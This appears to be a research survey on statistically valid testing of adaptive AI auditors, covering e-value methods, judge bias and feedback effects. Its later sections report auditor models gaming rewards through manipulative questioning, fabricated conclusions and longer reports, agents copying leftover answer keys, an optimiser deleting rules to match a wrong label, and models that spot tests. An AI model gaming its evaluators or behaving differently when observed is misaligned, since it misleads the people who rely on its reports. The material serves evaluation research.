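For a budget of 5 and noise of about 5 percentage points, the factor is 1.2 with 1,000 targets. With 56 targets, the number in AuditBench, it is about 36, which gives almost no protection. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes another limit of Thresholdout, that the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the held-out set's size. The paper's own method reveals less because it answers only yes or no.

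When targets are expensive and few, it is safer to make every choice using practice targets and test on the held-out ones only once. Public benchmarks become unreliable faster because many teams look at the same results and nobody counts how often. Benchmark builders can slow this by keeping some targets private.

### Learning within a target, then starting again

The main objection to freezing the auditor is that it removes the ability that makes it useful, which is following up a near miss. In Skapars and Manino's experiment, revising its approach after each score improved the auditor's result by about 15 points over independent attempts. A test that prevents such revision would underrate an auditor that will be free to adapt in real use.

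Supporters of freezing reply that the auditor can learn any amount about each new target, provided that it is reset before the next one. After training, the engineer saves a copy of the auditor, including any threshold set during a warm-up. For each held-out chatbot, the engineer loads this copy, lets it send perhaps 40 probes and adapt to the replies, and records its verdict. The engineer then discards everything the auditor learned from that chatbot, including any weight changes.

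The judge can still score individual replies during the audit, but it must not reveal the answer. In the refund example, the judge needs the shop's rules, which an auditor would have in any real audit. It shouldn't have the list of planted errors, because a comment such as "this is the faulty-goods mistake" would tell the auditor what verdict to give. The auditor also shouldn't learn afterwards whether its verdict was right.

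AuditBench's agent works in much the same way, exploring freely during a run and then starting over. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that people can't start over like this, since a team that has learned the answer to an auditing game can't play it again.

Resetting the auditor between targets means that the same auditor tests each one, so their order doesn't matter. If the engineer builds 100 chatbots independently and the auditor is 80% accurate, the standard error of its score is 4 percentage points. Repeating the audit on the same chatbots helps less than building new ones. AuditBench has 896 runs for each tool but only 14 behaviours, and success varies greatly between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in 17 of 64. Its success on a fifteenth behaviour is therefore much less certain than one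 might expect from 896 runs.

Resetting also underestimates the performance of an auditor that will keep its notes from one customer's chatbot to the next. To measure what those notes add, the engineer can save copies of the auditor after 0, 20 and 50 practice targets, then test each copy on the held-out targets, with resets. If accuracy rises with practice, the auditor has learned something that carries over to chatbots it has never seen. All the copies can share one set of held-out targets, as long as nobody uses the results to change the auditor and test it again. Sharing targets saves little work when each one is made by editing a few lines of instructions, but a great deal when each one requires retraining a model with 70 billion parameters.

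## The case for counting every trial with tests that allow for learning

Discarding a warm-up uses up trials, and scoring a frozen auditor requires new targets. A developer with one chatbot and a few dozen expert-scored replies may not have enough of either. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, propose keeping every trial and changing the statistical method. Their method lets the auditor choose each test using all the earlier results, learn throughout the run and stop at any point. It can establish that a target has a weak spot, but it doesn't estimate the auditor's accuracy.

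The saving matters most in small audits. Zhou and colleagues cite practitioners' guides that recommend 10 to 50 test cases, and a 20-trial warm-up would use many or all of them. Keeping every trial also removes the temptation to choose a cut-off afterwards that makes the results look better.

### Why ordinary tests fail

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the engineer fixes the number of trials in advance and runs the test once. If the engineer reruns it after every trial and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is higher and approaches 100% as the trials continue. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated medical trials in which researchers looked at the data 20 times. Using rules meant for a single look, they found a false benefit from a useless treatment in 13%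 to 15% of trials. One of these rules declared success once the treatment had a 97.5% probability of being better, and they had to raise this threshold to about 99.8% to bring false alarms down to 2.5%.

When an auditor chooses its tests based on past results, its hit rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary customers get a wrong answer, and no correction for repeated looks can fix that. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask only whether the target has a weak spot.

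### The model's null and the auditor's null

A null hypothesis is a claim that a test tries to reject. Zhou and colleagues use two "dueling" null hypotheses about groups of inputs, such as all questions about sale goods. For a group S, let μ(S) be its share of real use and V(S) be the target's average score on it, where a correct reply scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

The model's null is the claim that the target has no sizeable weak group:

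V(S) ≥ q for every group S with μ(S) ≥ ε.

The engineer chooses q, the lowest acceptable score, and ε, the smallest share of use a group can have and still count. With q = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, the refund chatbot must answer correctly at least 80% of the time in every group that makes up 5% or more of customers' questions, and nobody has to list the groups beforehand.

The auditor's null is the claim that this auditor will find a weak group within a budget of m trials and stay with weak groups from then on. If S_t is the group it tests in trial t, the claim is that some trial τ, no later than m, exists for which

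V(S_t) < q for every t ≥ τ.

Rejecting the auditor's null means that the target has passed this audit. The two claims can't both be true, but both can be false.

| Situation | Model's null | Auditor's null | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target has no weak group | True | False | Pass |
| The auditor finds a weak group in time and stays with weak groups | False | True | Weak group detected |
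| The target has a weak group, but the auditor doesn't find it in time | False | False | Either |

An engineer can test both claims, each at the 5% level, without tightening the threshold. Since at most one claim is true, the chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim is still at most 5%. But in the last row of the table, a pass counts as correct even though the target is flawed.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

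We can test the model's null by imagining a bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the target will do badly. Before each trial, the auditor picks a group and the bettor sets the odds. After the reply, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by the payoff. The only rule, given in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), is that the expected payoff must be no more than 1 if the null is true. If the bettor gets rich, either the bettor was lucky or the null is false.

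Wealth that follows this rule is an e-process, meaning that its expected value under the null is at most 1 whatever rule decides when to stop. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 under the null is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a bettor who stopped at 20 would otherwise have an expected wealth above 1. The engineer rejects the null when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. Tests built on this inequality are called "anytime-valid".

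The simplest payoff compares how likely the reply is under two success rates. If p(Y; γ) is the probability of result Y when the chance of a correct reply is γ, wealth after t trials is

E_t = ∏ p(Y_k; q − δ)/p(Y_k; q), for k = 1 to t,

where q − δ is the lower success rate on which the bettor is betting. With q = 0.8 and q − δ = 0.6, a correct reply multiplies wealth by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and a wrong one by 0.4/0.2 = 2. If the group's true score is exactly 80%, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1. If it is 90%, the expected payoff is 0.875. These sums are the same whether the auditor chose the group at random, from a checklist or after studying forty earlier replies, so learning doesn't make the test invalid.

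Parts of the idea are much older than language models. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, show that this likelihood-ratio test matches Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, except that it has no lower limit at which the engineer accepts the null hypothesis. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, had already used betting to audit whether a model treats groups of people fairly.

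This flexibility usually makes a test less likely to detect a real effect. Brannath and Fischer explain that conventional designs are meant to use the whole permitted error rate, while e-process tests often leave part of it unused. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulations with 20 planned looks, a conventional method designed for that schedule detected a real effect in 86.1% of trials and the betting method in 72.3%. Under continuous monitoring, which is closer to an audit that checks after every reply, the betting method detected the effect more often. An e-process test also lets an engineer continue an inconclusive audit later. If one audit ends with a wealth of 8 and a second audit of the same chatbot reaches 2.5, the product is 20 and the engineer can reject the null.

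### Spreading the bets over possible starting points

Early trials can still delay detection, even in a valid test. Suppose the refund auditor spends 16 trials on questions the chatbot answers correctly, then discovers the faulty-goods error and gets only wrong answers from then on. By trial 16 the bettor's wealth has fallen to 0.75¹⁶, or about 0.01. Reaching 20 from there takes 11 wrong answers in a row, whereas a bettor who had known to start at trial 17 would have needed five.

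Nobody knows the right starting point in advance, so Zhou and colleagues spread the bets over many. Suppose the bettor divides the initial wealth of 1 into 40 equal stakes. The first stake is in play from trial 1, the second from trial 2, and so on, and each ignores everything that happened before it started. Total wealth is

W_t = (1/40) · (E_{1:t} + E_{2:t} + … + E_{t:t}),

where E_{j:t} is the product of the payoffs from trial j to trial t. (The formula holds up to trial 40, and from then on all 40 stakes are in play.) A weighted average of valid games is also a valid game, so the threshold of 20 doesn't change. The approach comes from changepoint detection, which looks for the moment when a stream of data starts to behave differently. *E-detectors* (2022) proves a similar averaging result there.

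After 16 correct answers and n wrong ones, the stakes that started during the opening are worth (0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75¹⁶) · 2ⁿ, or 2.97 · 2ⁿ, before the division by 40. The stakes that started during the wrong answers add 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. Total wealth is therefore

(4.97 · 2ⁿ − 2)/40.

This is 15.9 after seven wrong answers and 31.8 after eight, so the spread version needs eight where the simple version needs 11.

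The stakes can differ in size. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), which applies the same idea to monitoring a model after release, gives the stake that starts at trial j a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)). These weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1 over infinitely many starting points, so the engineer doesn't have to stop at 40. The table shows how many wrong answers in a row each version needs to reach 20 in the refund example.

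| Correct answers at the start | One start, at trial 1 | 40 equal stakes | Shrinking stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 16 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| 30 | 17 | 8 | 12 |

Spreading the bets with equal stakes requires four extra trials when the auditor finds the weak group immediately, but nine fewer when the auditor takes 30 trials to learn. The engineer has to choose the weights before the audit, because choosing them afterwards would amount to picking the most favorable starting point.

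The bettor can also learn how much to bet. With the fixed alternative of 0.6, wealth tends to grow only if the group's true score is below about 71%. A group that scores 75% is weak by the engineer's definition, but the bettor will usually lose money on it. Zhou and colleagues therefore try replacing 0.6 with an estimate based on earlier trials. Using an estimate helps most with severe faults. Even a bettor who knew that the true score was 75% would typically need about 400 trials to reach a wealth of 20, because 75% is hard to distinguish from 80%.

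### Altered science questions

Zhou and colleagues compared four tests, which combined single or spread starting points with fixed or adaptive bets. They first used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They simulated right and wrong answers, rather than having an AI system answer the questions, so that they would know the truth. They set q at 85% and made chemistry the weak subject.

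| Version of the target | Simulated accuracy in chemistry |
|---|---|
| Large fault | 25–40% |
| Medium fault | 50–75% |
| Small fault | 60–77% |
| No fault | 92–96% |

Accuracy in biology and physics was at least 85% throughout. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, and the researchers repeated every setting 100 times.

The adaptive auditor was a set of small neural networks that predicted from a question's text whether the target would answer correctly. After each answer, it retrained and then chose from the 5% of questions with the lowest predicted scores if those scores were below q. Otherwise, it explored more widely. Its input did not include the question's subject.

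Of the four tests, the one with spread starting points and adaptive bets detected the faults most often. Spreading the starting points made little difference when the bet was fixed. It saves three trials with a fixed bet in the refund example, but that is a favourable case because a long run of correct answers is followed by only wrong ones. In the experiment, spreading helped mainly by letting the adaptive bets match the fault the auditor had found, without also having to suit the early trials.

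In the best case, when the auditor knew the weak spot from the start, the statistical test needed as few as 15 to 25 questions.

When the target had no fault, none of the methods reported one. A hundred repeats without a false alarm are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is below the permitted 5%. But this wasn't a demanding check, because chemistry scored well above the threshold. A target that scored exactly 85% in every group would have made false alarms more likely.

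### Clinical notes

The second experiment used real mistakes from a language-model system that had read 81 notes about hospital patients and extracted information in 28 categories, such as housing, substance use and family contacts. Human experts had extracted the same information, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts in 88% of them, but agreement ranged from 58% for whether a patient was a high priority to 100% for the date of last substance use. Zhou and colleagues set q at 83%, and agreement was below that in 11 of the 28 categories.

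The auditor started with 20 random comparisons and could make up to 400. Over 40 repeats, combining spread starting points with adaptive bets again gave the highest detection rate and needed the fewest comparisons, apart from an auditor that had been told which categories were weak. The adaptive auditor saw the text of each note and a description of its category but no accuracy figures, yet it learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The rank correlation between how often it sampled a category and the system's accuracy there was −0.84, where −1 would mean that it always sampled a category more often than any category with higher accuracy.

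These results are more realistic than the simulated ones, but all 40 repeats used the same 81 notes. They show how much the auditor's path varies from run to run, but give little evidence of how the method would do at another hospital. The experiment also can't measure false alarms, because the system did have weak categories.

### When the auditor writes its own tests

Neither experiment closely matches an audit in which a language model invents each probe. The guarantee holds in full only if the auditor names a group that makes up at least ε of real use and the test case is a fresh random draw from that group. An auditor that writes its own probes may break both conditions.

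Suppose the refund chatbot always gives the same wrong answer to one question about a cracked kettle. An auditor that asks the question five times will raise the simple bettor's money from 1 to 32, although it has learned only one fact. Rewording the question slightly hardly helps. The repeated failures prove that the chatbot gets this question wrong, but the fault may affect far fewer than 5% of customers.

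Zhou and colleagues discuss this case, and they also tested a version of the science experiment in which a language model wrote the questions in advance. They advise describing such an audit in terms of the questions the generator produces. A detected failure then means that the auditor found some weak group, possibly smaller than ε. A clean result means only that the auditor found no weak group among the generator's questions, which may leave out much of what real customers ask.

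The shop could avoid the problem if it had a log of real questions. The auditor would describe a group in words, such as "sale goods that arrived broken", and a program would draw a matching question at random from the log. The auditor could still follow up a near miss, but couldn't find failures that no logged question would trigger.

### What a clean audit shows

Zhou and colleagues prove that, until the trial budget runs out, no valid test of the auditor's null has power (the chance of correctly rejecting a false null) above its error rate. The reason is that an auditor that has found nothing by trial 39 of a 40-trial budget may still find the fault in trial 40. Suppose one auditor never finds a weak group, and a second behaves identically through trial 39 but moves to a weak group in trial 40. The auditor's null is true for the second auditor, so a valid test at the 5% level rejects it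 at most 5% of the time. The two audits look the same before trial 40, so up to that point the test can't reject the first auditor's null more often either. A developer who stops early because everything looks fine therefore has no statistical basis for declaring a pass.

The test of the auditor's null therefore starts at trial m. The bettor now bets that the target will do well. With q = 0.8 and an alternative of 0.9, each correct answer multiplies wealth by 1.125 and each wrong one halves it. Reaching a wealth of 20 takes at least 26 correct answers, so with m = 40 the earliest possible pass is at trial 65. Detecting a weak group could take as few as five trials.

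Even a valid pass depends as much on the auditor as on the target. In the science experiment, auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance were poor at finding the weak subject and often passed a flawed target. These passes were formally correct because those auditors weren't going to find the fault. Better auditors took much longer to pass a sound target because they kept choosing the questions on which it did worst.

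Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for the weight of a clean result. If an audit detects a failure with probability a when the target is unsafe and b when it is safe, a clean result multiplies the odds that the target is unsafe by

(1 − a)/(1 − b).

Suppose a target has a 50% chance of being unsafe before the audit, and the auditor wrongly flags 5% of safe targets (b). If the auditor catches 90% of unsafe targets (a) and finds nothing wrong with this one, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 10%. If the auditor catches only 10% of unsafe targets, the chance falls only to about 49%. A developer can estimate a and b by running the auditor on held-out targets with and without planted faults, but these estimates may not hold for other kinds of faults.

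### When a pass certifies the target

Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass can certify the whole target if the auditor is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that whenever a sizeable weak group exists, the auditor's choices eventually settle on groups that score below q. No auditor can do this when the target is sound, so a consistent auditor's result comes to match whether the target is sound as the budget grows without limit.

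Several conditions have to hold before a developer can rely on this.

- The auditor must keep exploring until it finds a weak group, if there is one. Some statistical learning methods come with a proof that they do. Language-model auditors generally don't, and an agent that stops testing a wrong rule, as Claude Opus 5 did in GemForge, clearly fails the condition.
- The budget must be large enough. The theorem describes what happens as m grows and gives no figure for a real audit. In 40 randomly chosen questions, there is a 13% chance that none comes from a weak group that makes up 5% of use.
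- The test cases must represent real use, and the scores must be correct.

A certificate would also cover only groups of at least the chosen size. With ε = 5% and q = 80%, a chatbot could give a wrong answer every time in a situation that arises in 0.5% of conversations. If it were right everywhere else, even the worst 5% group would score 90%, and the model's null would be true. Developers who worry about rare but serious failures would need a much smaller ε, which would make the auditor's search much harder.

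The budget is partly a matter of judgement. Zhou and colleagues suggest a larger m for high-risk uses, or one close to the number of questions a typical user might try. Their comparisons between methods were similar with budgets of 10, 40 and 70 trials, so the ranking of the tests doesn't seem to depend much on the budget. But a pass after 10 trials still supports a weaker claim about the target than a pass after 70.

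### How common the failure is

The method tests whether a weak group exists, not how often the target fails overall. A chatbot that gets 15% of replies wrong on every subject satisfies the model's null at q = 0.8. A chatbot that is wrong only about one subject, but always wrong about it, violates the null even if that subject makes up 5% of questions and the chatbot therefore makes a third as many mistakes as the first.

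Estimating the overall failure rate requires more control over the sampling. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lets the choice of questions depend on past results, but every question must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If some of these chances are very small, the bettor has to bet cautiously, so evidence builds slowly. A language model that makes up each probe as it goes doesn't have a list of these chances.

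In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, which matters to a developer about to release a system. Because early sessions turn up many new failures, they also divide their bets among different starting points, and they compare each later start to a "warm start". The sessions must be random samples of expected use, or differ from it in a known way. On recorded sessions with coding agents, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10%, far more than the 15 to 25 questions that were enough to expose a known weak spot.

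### Wrong scores and later versions

An e-process doesn't protect against a judge's errors. Suppose a group's true score is 90%, but the judge wrongly fails 30% of the correct replies. The recorded score is then 63%, and the simple bettor will typically reach 20 in about 40 trials. A learning auditor makes such a false alarm more likely, because it keeps returning to the kinds of replies the judge misreads. A judge that misses real failures can lead to an undeserved pass.

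Some newer methods allow for the judge's mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) keeps the risk of certifying an unreliable model below a chosen level even with an imperfect judge, though a worse judge makes it harder for a good model to pass. Li, Hays and colleagues adjust the bets using human checks of a random sample of the judge's work. On the coding sessions, this cut human checks from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. This is worthwhile when running the system is cheap and expert time is expensive. Every real failure must have some chance of being checked by a person. Otherwise, the method could overlook a kind of failure that the judge always misses.

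A valid result also applies only to the version of the target that the auditor tested. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) point out that a company could change its model after an audit while keeping the answers the auditor saw. They look for sets of questions that would establish a model's fairness despite such a change, and find that this may take more questions than estimating fairness once. Their approach requires knowing which family of models the company uses, which is seldom practical for a large language model. Auditing each new version of the refund chatbot would be simpler. The wealth from the old version shouldn't carry over, because those bets were about a different target.

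## What the feedback teaches the auditor

An auditor's score may rise over forty trials because the auditor has become better at finding out how the target behaves. It may also rise because the auditor has only learned what the judge rewards, such as dramatic transcripts or confident wording, and the learning curve can look the same in both cases.

This affects every method described so far. Freezing the auditor doesn't help if the same judge then scores the frozen version. Discarding a warm-up may make things worse, because in the remaining trials the auditor has learned the most about what the judge scores highly. An e-process is also affected, because it takes the judge's scores as given.

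### Three rewards, three kinds of auditor

The clearest evidence comes from *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), posted on Anthropic's research blog in October. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to audit other models, and tried several ways of rewarding it.

The auditor's first reward was a score, derived from Petri, for how concerning the target's behaviour looked. The targets were ordinary production models. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. Some of its audits became attempts to pressure the target into confessing, and others failed.

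The second reward was a plain yes or no on targets with a hidden behaviour written into their system prompts. This time the auditor learned to announce conclusions it hadn't established, and its questioning became aggressive and manipulative. The refund chatbot example shows how an auditor can learn to announce such conclusions. If every training copy has the faulty-goods error, an auditor that asks one question about a kettle and writes "I have confirmed that it mishandles faulty goods" is always right. A yes-or-no reward gives it the same score as an auditor that tested the rule properly.

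Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This reward was harder to game, probably because neither investigation could win by having an easier or more alarming target, and unsupported claims were compared with a report that might contain real evidence. But the auditor could still game the reward by writing longer reports if the judge preferred them.

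Even with comparisons, an auditor that is trained only on flawed targets can learn to report a flaw in every target. Rosu and Wang found they had to include targets with no planted flaws to keep false positives low. In their best version, these targets made up half of each training batch.

After three passes through the training data, that version scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. It scored 99.6 for false-positive calibration (higher means fewer false alarms). An auditor that never accused any target would also score well on that measure, so the result is impressive only alongside the audit-quality score. Realism rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above the 13.1 for Opus 4.6, although the training didn't reward it separately. The trained auditor also did well on AuditBench, where the targets have flaws trained into them and the auditor used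 different software. This makes it less likely that the auditor had learned only the quirks of its own training set.

These are the developer's own measurements, and both auditors are Anthropic models. Rosu and Wang have released their code, so other researchers can repeat the work.

They also sorted 81,000 transcripts by the strategy the auditor used. The best version had settled on controlled experiments. It varied the framing and the scenario and treated each reply as data instead of pushing for a confession. An engineer can check a sample of transcripts from late in training for the same signs. A rising score is more believable if the auditor changes one detail at a time and its conclusions follow from the replies.

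### A judge that is wrong in one direction

If a judge's mistakes all lean the same way, the auditor can learn them, because they don't cancel out over many trials as random mistakes tend to. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this in commercial systems that review contracts and computer code. One model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the changes that raised a judge's score, much as an auditor might revise its written lessons.

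In one case, the judge gave too much weight to certain technical terms, so the optimising model made every explanation begin with a stock preamble full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. In another case, a data error had labelled a contract with missing tax clauses as compliant. The optimising model deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which made the system's output match the wrong label.

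Wahi made the judge's instructions stricter in four successive rewrites, but none raised its exact agreement with the reference scores above the original 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. This change is easy to make and worth making, but the evidence for it is thin. The judge matched the reference scores on 28 of only 54 collections of code, up from 23 just before the change and 25 with the original instructions. People had scored only 15 of the 54, and a model had supplied the rest of the reference scores.

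Using several judges doesn't remove an error they share. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, compared seven judge configurations' ratings of 65 audit transcripts with one person's. The ratings measured how clearly the target had voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. All seven configurations' scores were lower than the person's on average, by between 0.15 and 2.80 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The average of two strong judges was closest to the person's ratings on individual transcripts, but it was still 0.44 points too low overall. Engineers also can't rely on a judge's stated confidence, which Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, found to be a weak guide to whether its verdict was right.

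If people label a sample of replies, an engineer can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Let s be the share of real failures that the judge flags, f the share of correct replies that it wrongly flags, and h the share of all replies that it flags. The corrected failure rate is

(h − f)/(s − f).

Suppose the refund shop's judge flags 90% of wrong replies and 30% of correct ones. If 10% of the chatbot's replies are wrong, the judge will flag 36% of all replies. The formula then gives the true failure rate as (0.36 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 10%.

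The correction fails if the auditor learns to write probes that confuse the judge. Suppose that by trial 40 the auditor's questions have become so convoluted that the judge wrongly flags half of the correct replies. If the chatbot still gets 10% wrong, the judge flags 54% of all replies. With the old error rates, the formula gives 40%, so the corrected score has quadrupled although the auditor is finding no more real failures than before.

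Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies a similar problem in comparisons between models. When two models share one set of judge error rates, the corrected comparison can favour the wrong model with high apparent confidence. An auditor may differ as much between trial 5 and trial 40 as two models do. People can check for this by labelling replies from both stages and estimating the judge's error rates separately for each.

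The auditor may also get hold of the answers. In Wahi's contract tests, some agents could open files left over from earlier evaluations. They copied the expected answers and scored 47 out of 47, while the same system scored 68.1% without access to the files. A badly written case exposed the copying, because its official answer treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no honest review would do. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. For the refund audit, the engineer could record in the answer key that one sound chatbot charges a "lamp fee" that it has never mentioned. An auditor that reports the lamp fee has almost certainly seen the key.

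### When the auditor judges its own tests

In some designs, the same model writes the tests and decides whether the target failed them. If this auditor misunderstands what counts as a failure, it writes tests based on that mistake, marks the replies as failures, and treats those results as a reason to write more tests like them.

In *Offscript*, Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025) built an auditor of this kind to check whether a chatbot follows its users' standing instructions, such as "keep answers short". They took 65 real instructions from Reddit and used GPT-5 Mini as the auditor. It could adapt its questions to the replies in current and earlier conversations, and it flagged any conversation in which the chatbot appeared to have broken the instruction.

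The auditor flagged at least one conversation for 84.6% of the instructions (the abstract gives 86.4%, as a share of conversations). Two people reviewed the flagged conversations. Both confirmed a violation in only 22.2% of them, and at least one did in 48.1%. The reviewers often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.38 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

The auditor caused some of the violations by contradicting the chatbot's instructions. One instruction was to use Australian spelling, but the auditor told the chatbot to reproduce American spellings exactly. Another was to answer concisely, but the auditor requested three paragraphs. In each case the chatbot followed the auditor's latest request, which few users would consider a fault.

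Self-judging may not have caused the low confirmation rate. Clark and colleagues didn't compare the auditor with a separate judge, and the disagreement between the reviewers suggests that many of the cases were unclear. The figures also don't measure how many real violations the auditor missed, since the reviewers saw only the conversations it had flagged. In a better check, a separate judge would assess all the conversations without seeing the auditor's opinions, and people would review a random sample of flagged and unflagged ones.

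### Over-correcting after one critique

An auditor can also overreact to accurate feedback. In the refund example, the judge once criticised the chatbot for adding a handling fee. An auditor that overreacted might then ask only about fees and never reach the faulty-goods rule.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri's audits look more like real use. Before sending a message, their auditor writes a draft. A copy of the target model explains what makes the draft look like a test, and the auditor revises it. The target model then compares the two versions, and the more realistic one remains a candidate. The researchers report that the auditor often over-corrected in response to a single critique and drifted away from what it was supposed to test.

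To fix this, they told the auditor that the critic has less context than the auditor does, and that feedback is "a signal and not a command". They also reminded both models of the purpose of the audit, and halfway through they told the auditor to get on with the test. After the auditor chose a message, they removed the critiques and rejected drafts from its history so that old criticism wouldn't accumulate.

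These measures reduced the drift but did not stop it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, 16 rounds of critique per message raised the realism score from 9% to 34%, but a separate score for how faithfully the auditor carried out its assignment fell from 0.89 to 0.79. With GPT-5.5, the faithfulness score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 after far fewer rounds.

To find out why GPT-5.5 caused more drift, the researchers replaced it with Claude Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, as the target, the critic or the model that chose between drafts. The auditor stayed on task only when Opus was the critic. Opus mentioned the specific goal of the audit in about 49% of its critiques, and GPT-5.5 did so in about 9%. Stopping GPT-5.5 from handing over finished rewrites made no difference, so the cause seems to have been the content of the advice rather than its form. The experiment covered only ten scenarios, chosen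 because the auditor had drifted in them before, but the result suggests that engineers should score the auditor's faithfulness to its assignment separately from whatever the feedback is meant to improve.

### Narrow and artificial probes

Feedback can steer an auditor towards one kind of failure, as it did when Perez and colleagues' auditor kept asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The style of the probes can also decide which failures come up. Ahlqvist and colleagues' more realistic audits were less blunt and built up more slowly, and in them Sonnet 4.6 was much more likely to go along with a doubtful request or a mistaken user, scoring high for this in 19 transcripts instead of 4. In one of the original audits, a user recited a dozen nutrition myths along with insults, and Sonnet corrected every myth. In the realistic version, the user said only that the advice felt unfair,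 and Sonnet dropped the most likely explanation.

GPT-5.5's results moved in the opposite direction. It had tended to take drastic steps on its own initiative when the scenario put it under great pressure, and the number of transcripts with high scores for this fell from 13 to 5. The auditor had mostly stopped creating such scenarios, so an engineer who looked only at the overall score would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 had behaved better.

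An engineer can check how feedback has changed the auditor by counting each kind of failure separately in early and late trials. If one kind disappears, the engineer can repeat some early probes to see whether the target still fails them. Using several targets may also help, since Rosu and Wang's auditors used a wider range of strategies after training against more than one family of models.

Rewarding alarming replies also encourages artificial scenarios, and a target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits in an earlier study. When they let the auditor hold several conversations per scenario and kept the one with the most concerning behaviour, the conversations they kept were, on average, far less realistic than those produced by critique and revision.

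The researchers measured realism by showing the target model an audit transcript and a real one and asking which looked more real. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit about half the time. Compared with ordinary audits, critique and revision raised the share of times the model picked the audit from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. These models could still usually spot the audit, and the method cost roughly 18 to 29 times as much as an ordinary audit. An engineer could run the same comparison on early and late probes to see whether an auditor's questions are becoming more artificial as it learns.

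### Four controls

A detector can score almost perfectly by relying on a trivial cue. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that a detector with an AUC of 0.978 relied almost wholly on one stock phrase. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the same measure as the AUROC that Goyal and colleagues used for lie detection. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

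Four controls can help an engineer work out what lies behind an auditor's rising score.

In the **no-feedback** comparison, the matched one already suggested for learning curves, a second group of auditors sees the target's replies but never the judge's scores or reasons. If both groups improve equally, the judge's feedback taught the auditors nothing useful. Ahlqvist and colleagues found in a similar comparison that letting the auditor write up to eight drafts and keep the most realistic barely improved realism, while repeated critiques improved it a great deal, so the content of the critiques mattered.

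**Shuffled feedback.** A third group receives real scores attached to the wrong probes. The engineer can take the scores from another auditor's finished run and assign them in random order. These auditors get the same mix of high and low scores, and the same prompting to try something new, but no information about which probes worked. The judge's written reasons are best left out because they would visibly refer to different probes. Random scores may also mislead an auditor and make it perform worse than one with no scores, so outperforming this group alone isn't enough to show that real feedback helps.

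The first two controls show whether the feedback matters, but they can't show whether the auditor learned about the target from it, because an auditor that is only learning what the judge scores highly also needs accurate scores.

A second judge that played no part in the auditor's learning scores the early and late transcripts in random order, without knowing which are which. Suppose the failure rate rises from 20% to 60% by the first judge's scores, but only from 20% to 30% by the second's. The second judge's scores then support only 10 points of the 40-point rise, and people should read a sample of the conversations on which the two disagree. A person or a program with the correct answers makes a better second judge than another language model, which may share the first judge's biases.

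Ahlqvist and colleagues tried this by having GPT-5.5 judge the coding audits of Opus 4.8 and Opus judge those of GPT-5.5. The size of the gains changed, but realism still improved under both judges. Human ratings also support the improvement. In 52 comparisons, a human rater found less suspicion of a test in the revised audit 31 times, more 4 times and the same amount 17 times. However, the rater could see the judges' explanations, and the researchers treated a transcript as free of suspicion if no judge had flagged it.

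They also show how much a score can fall when it excludes the comparisons used to choose the result. They gave the auditor several conversations per scenario and picked the most realistic one. With Sonnet 4.6, the chosen conversations scored 25.8% on the comparisons used to pick them and 17.6% on separate ones. With Opus 4.8, the score fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, slightly below the 2.0% of an ordinary audit.

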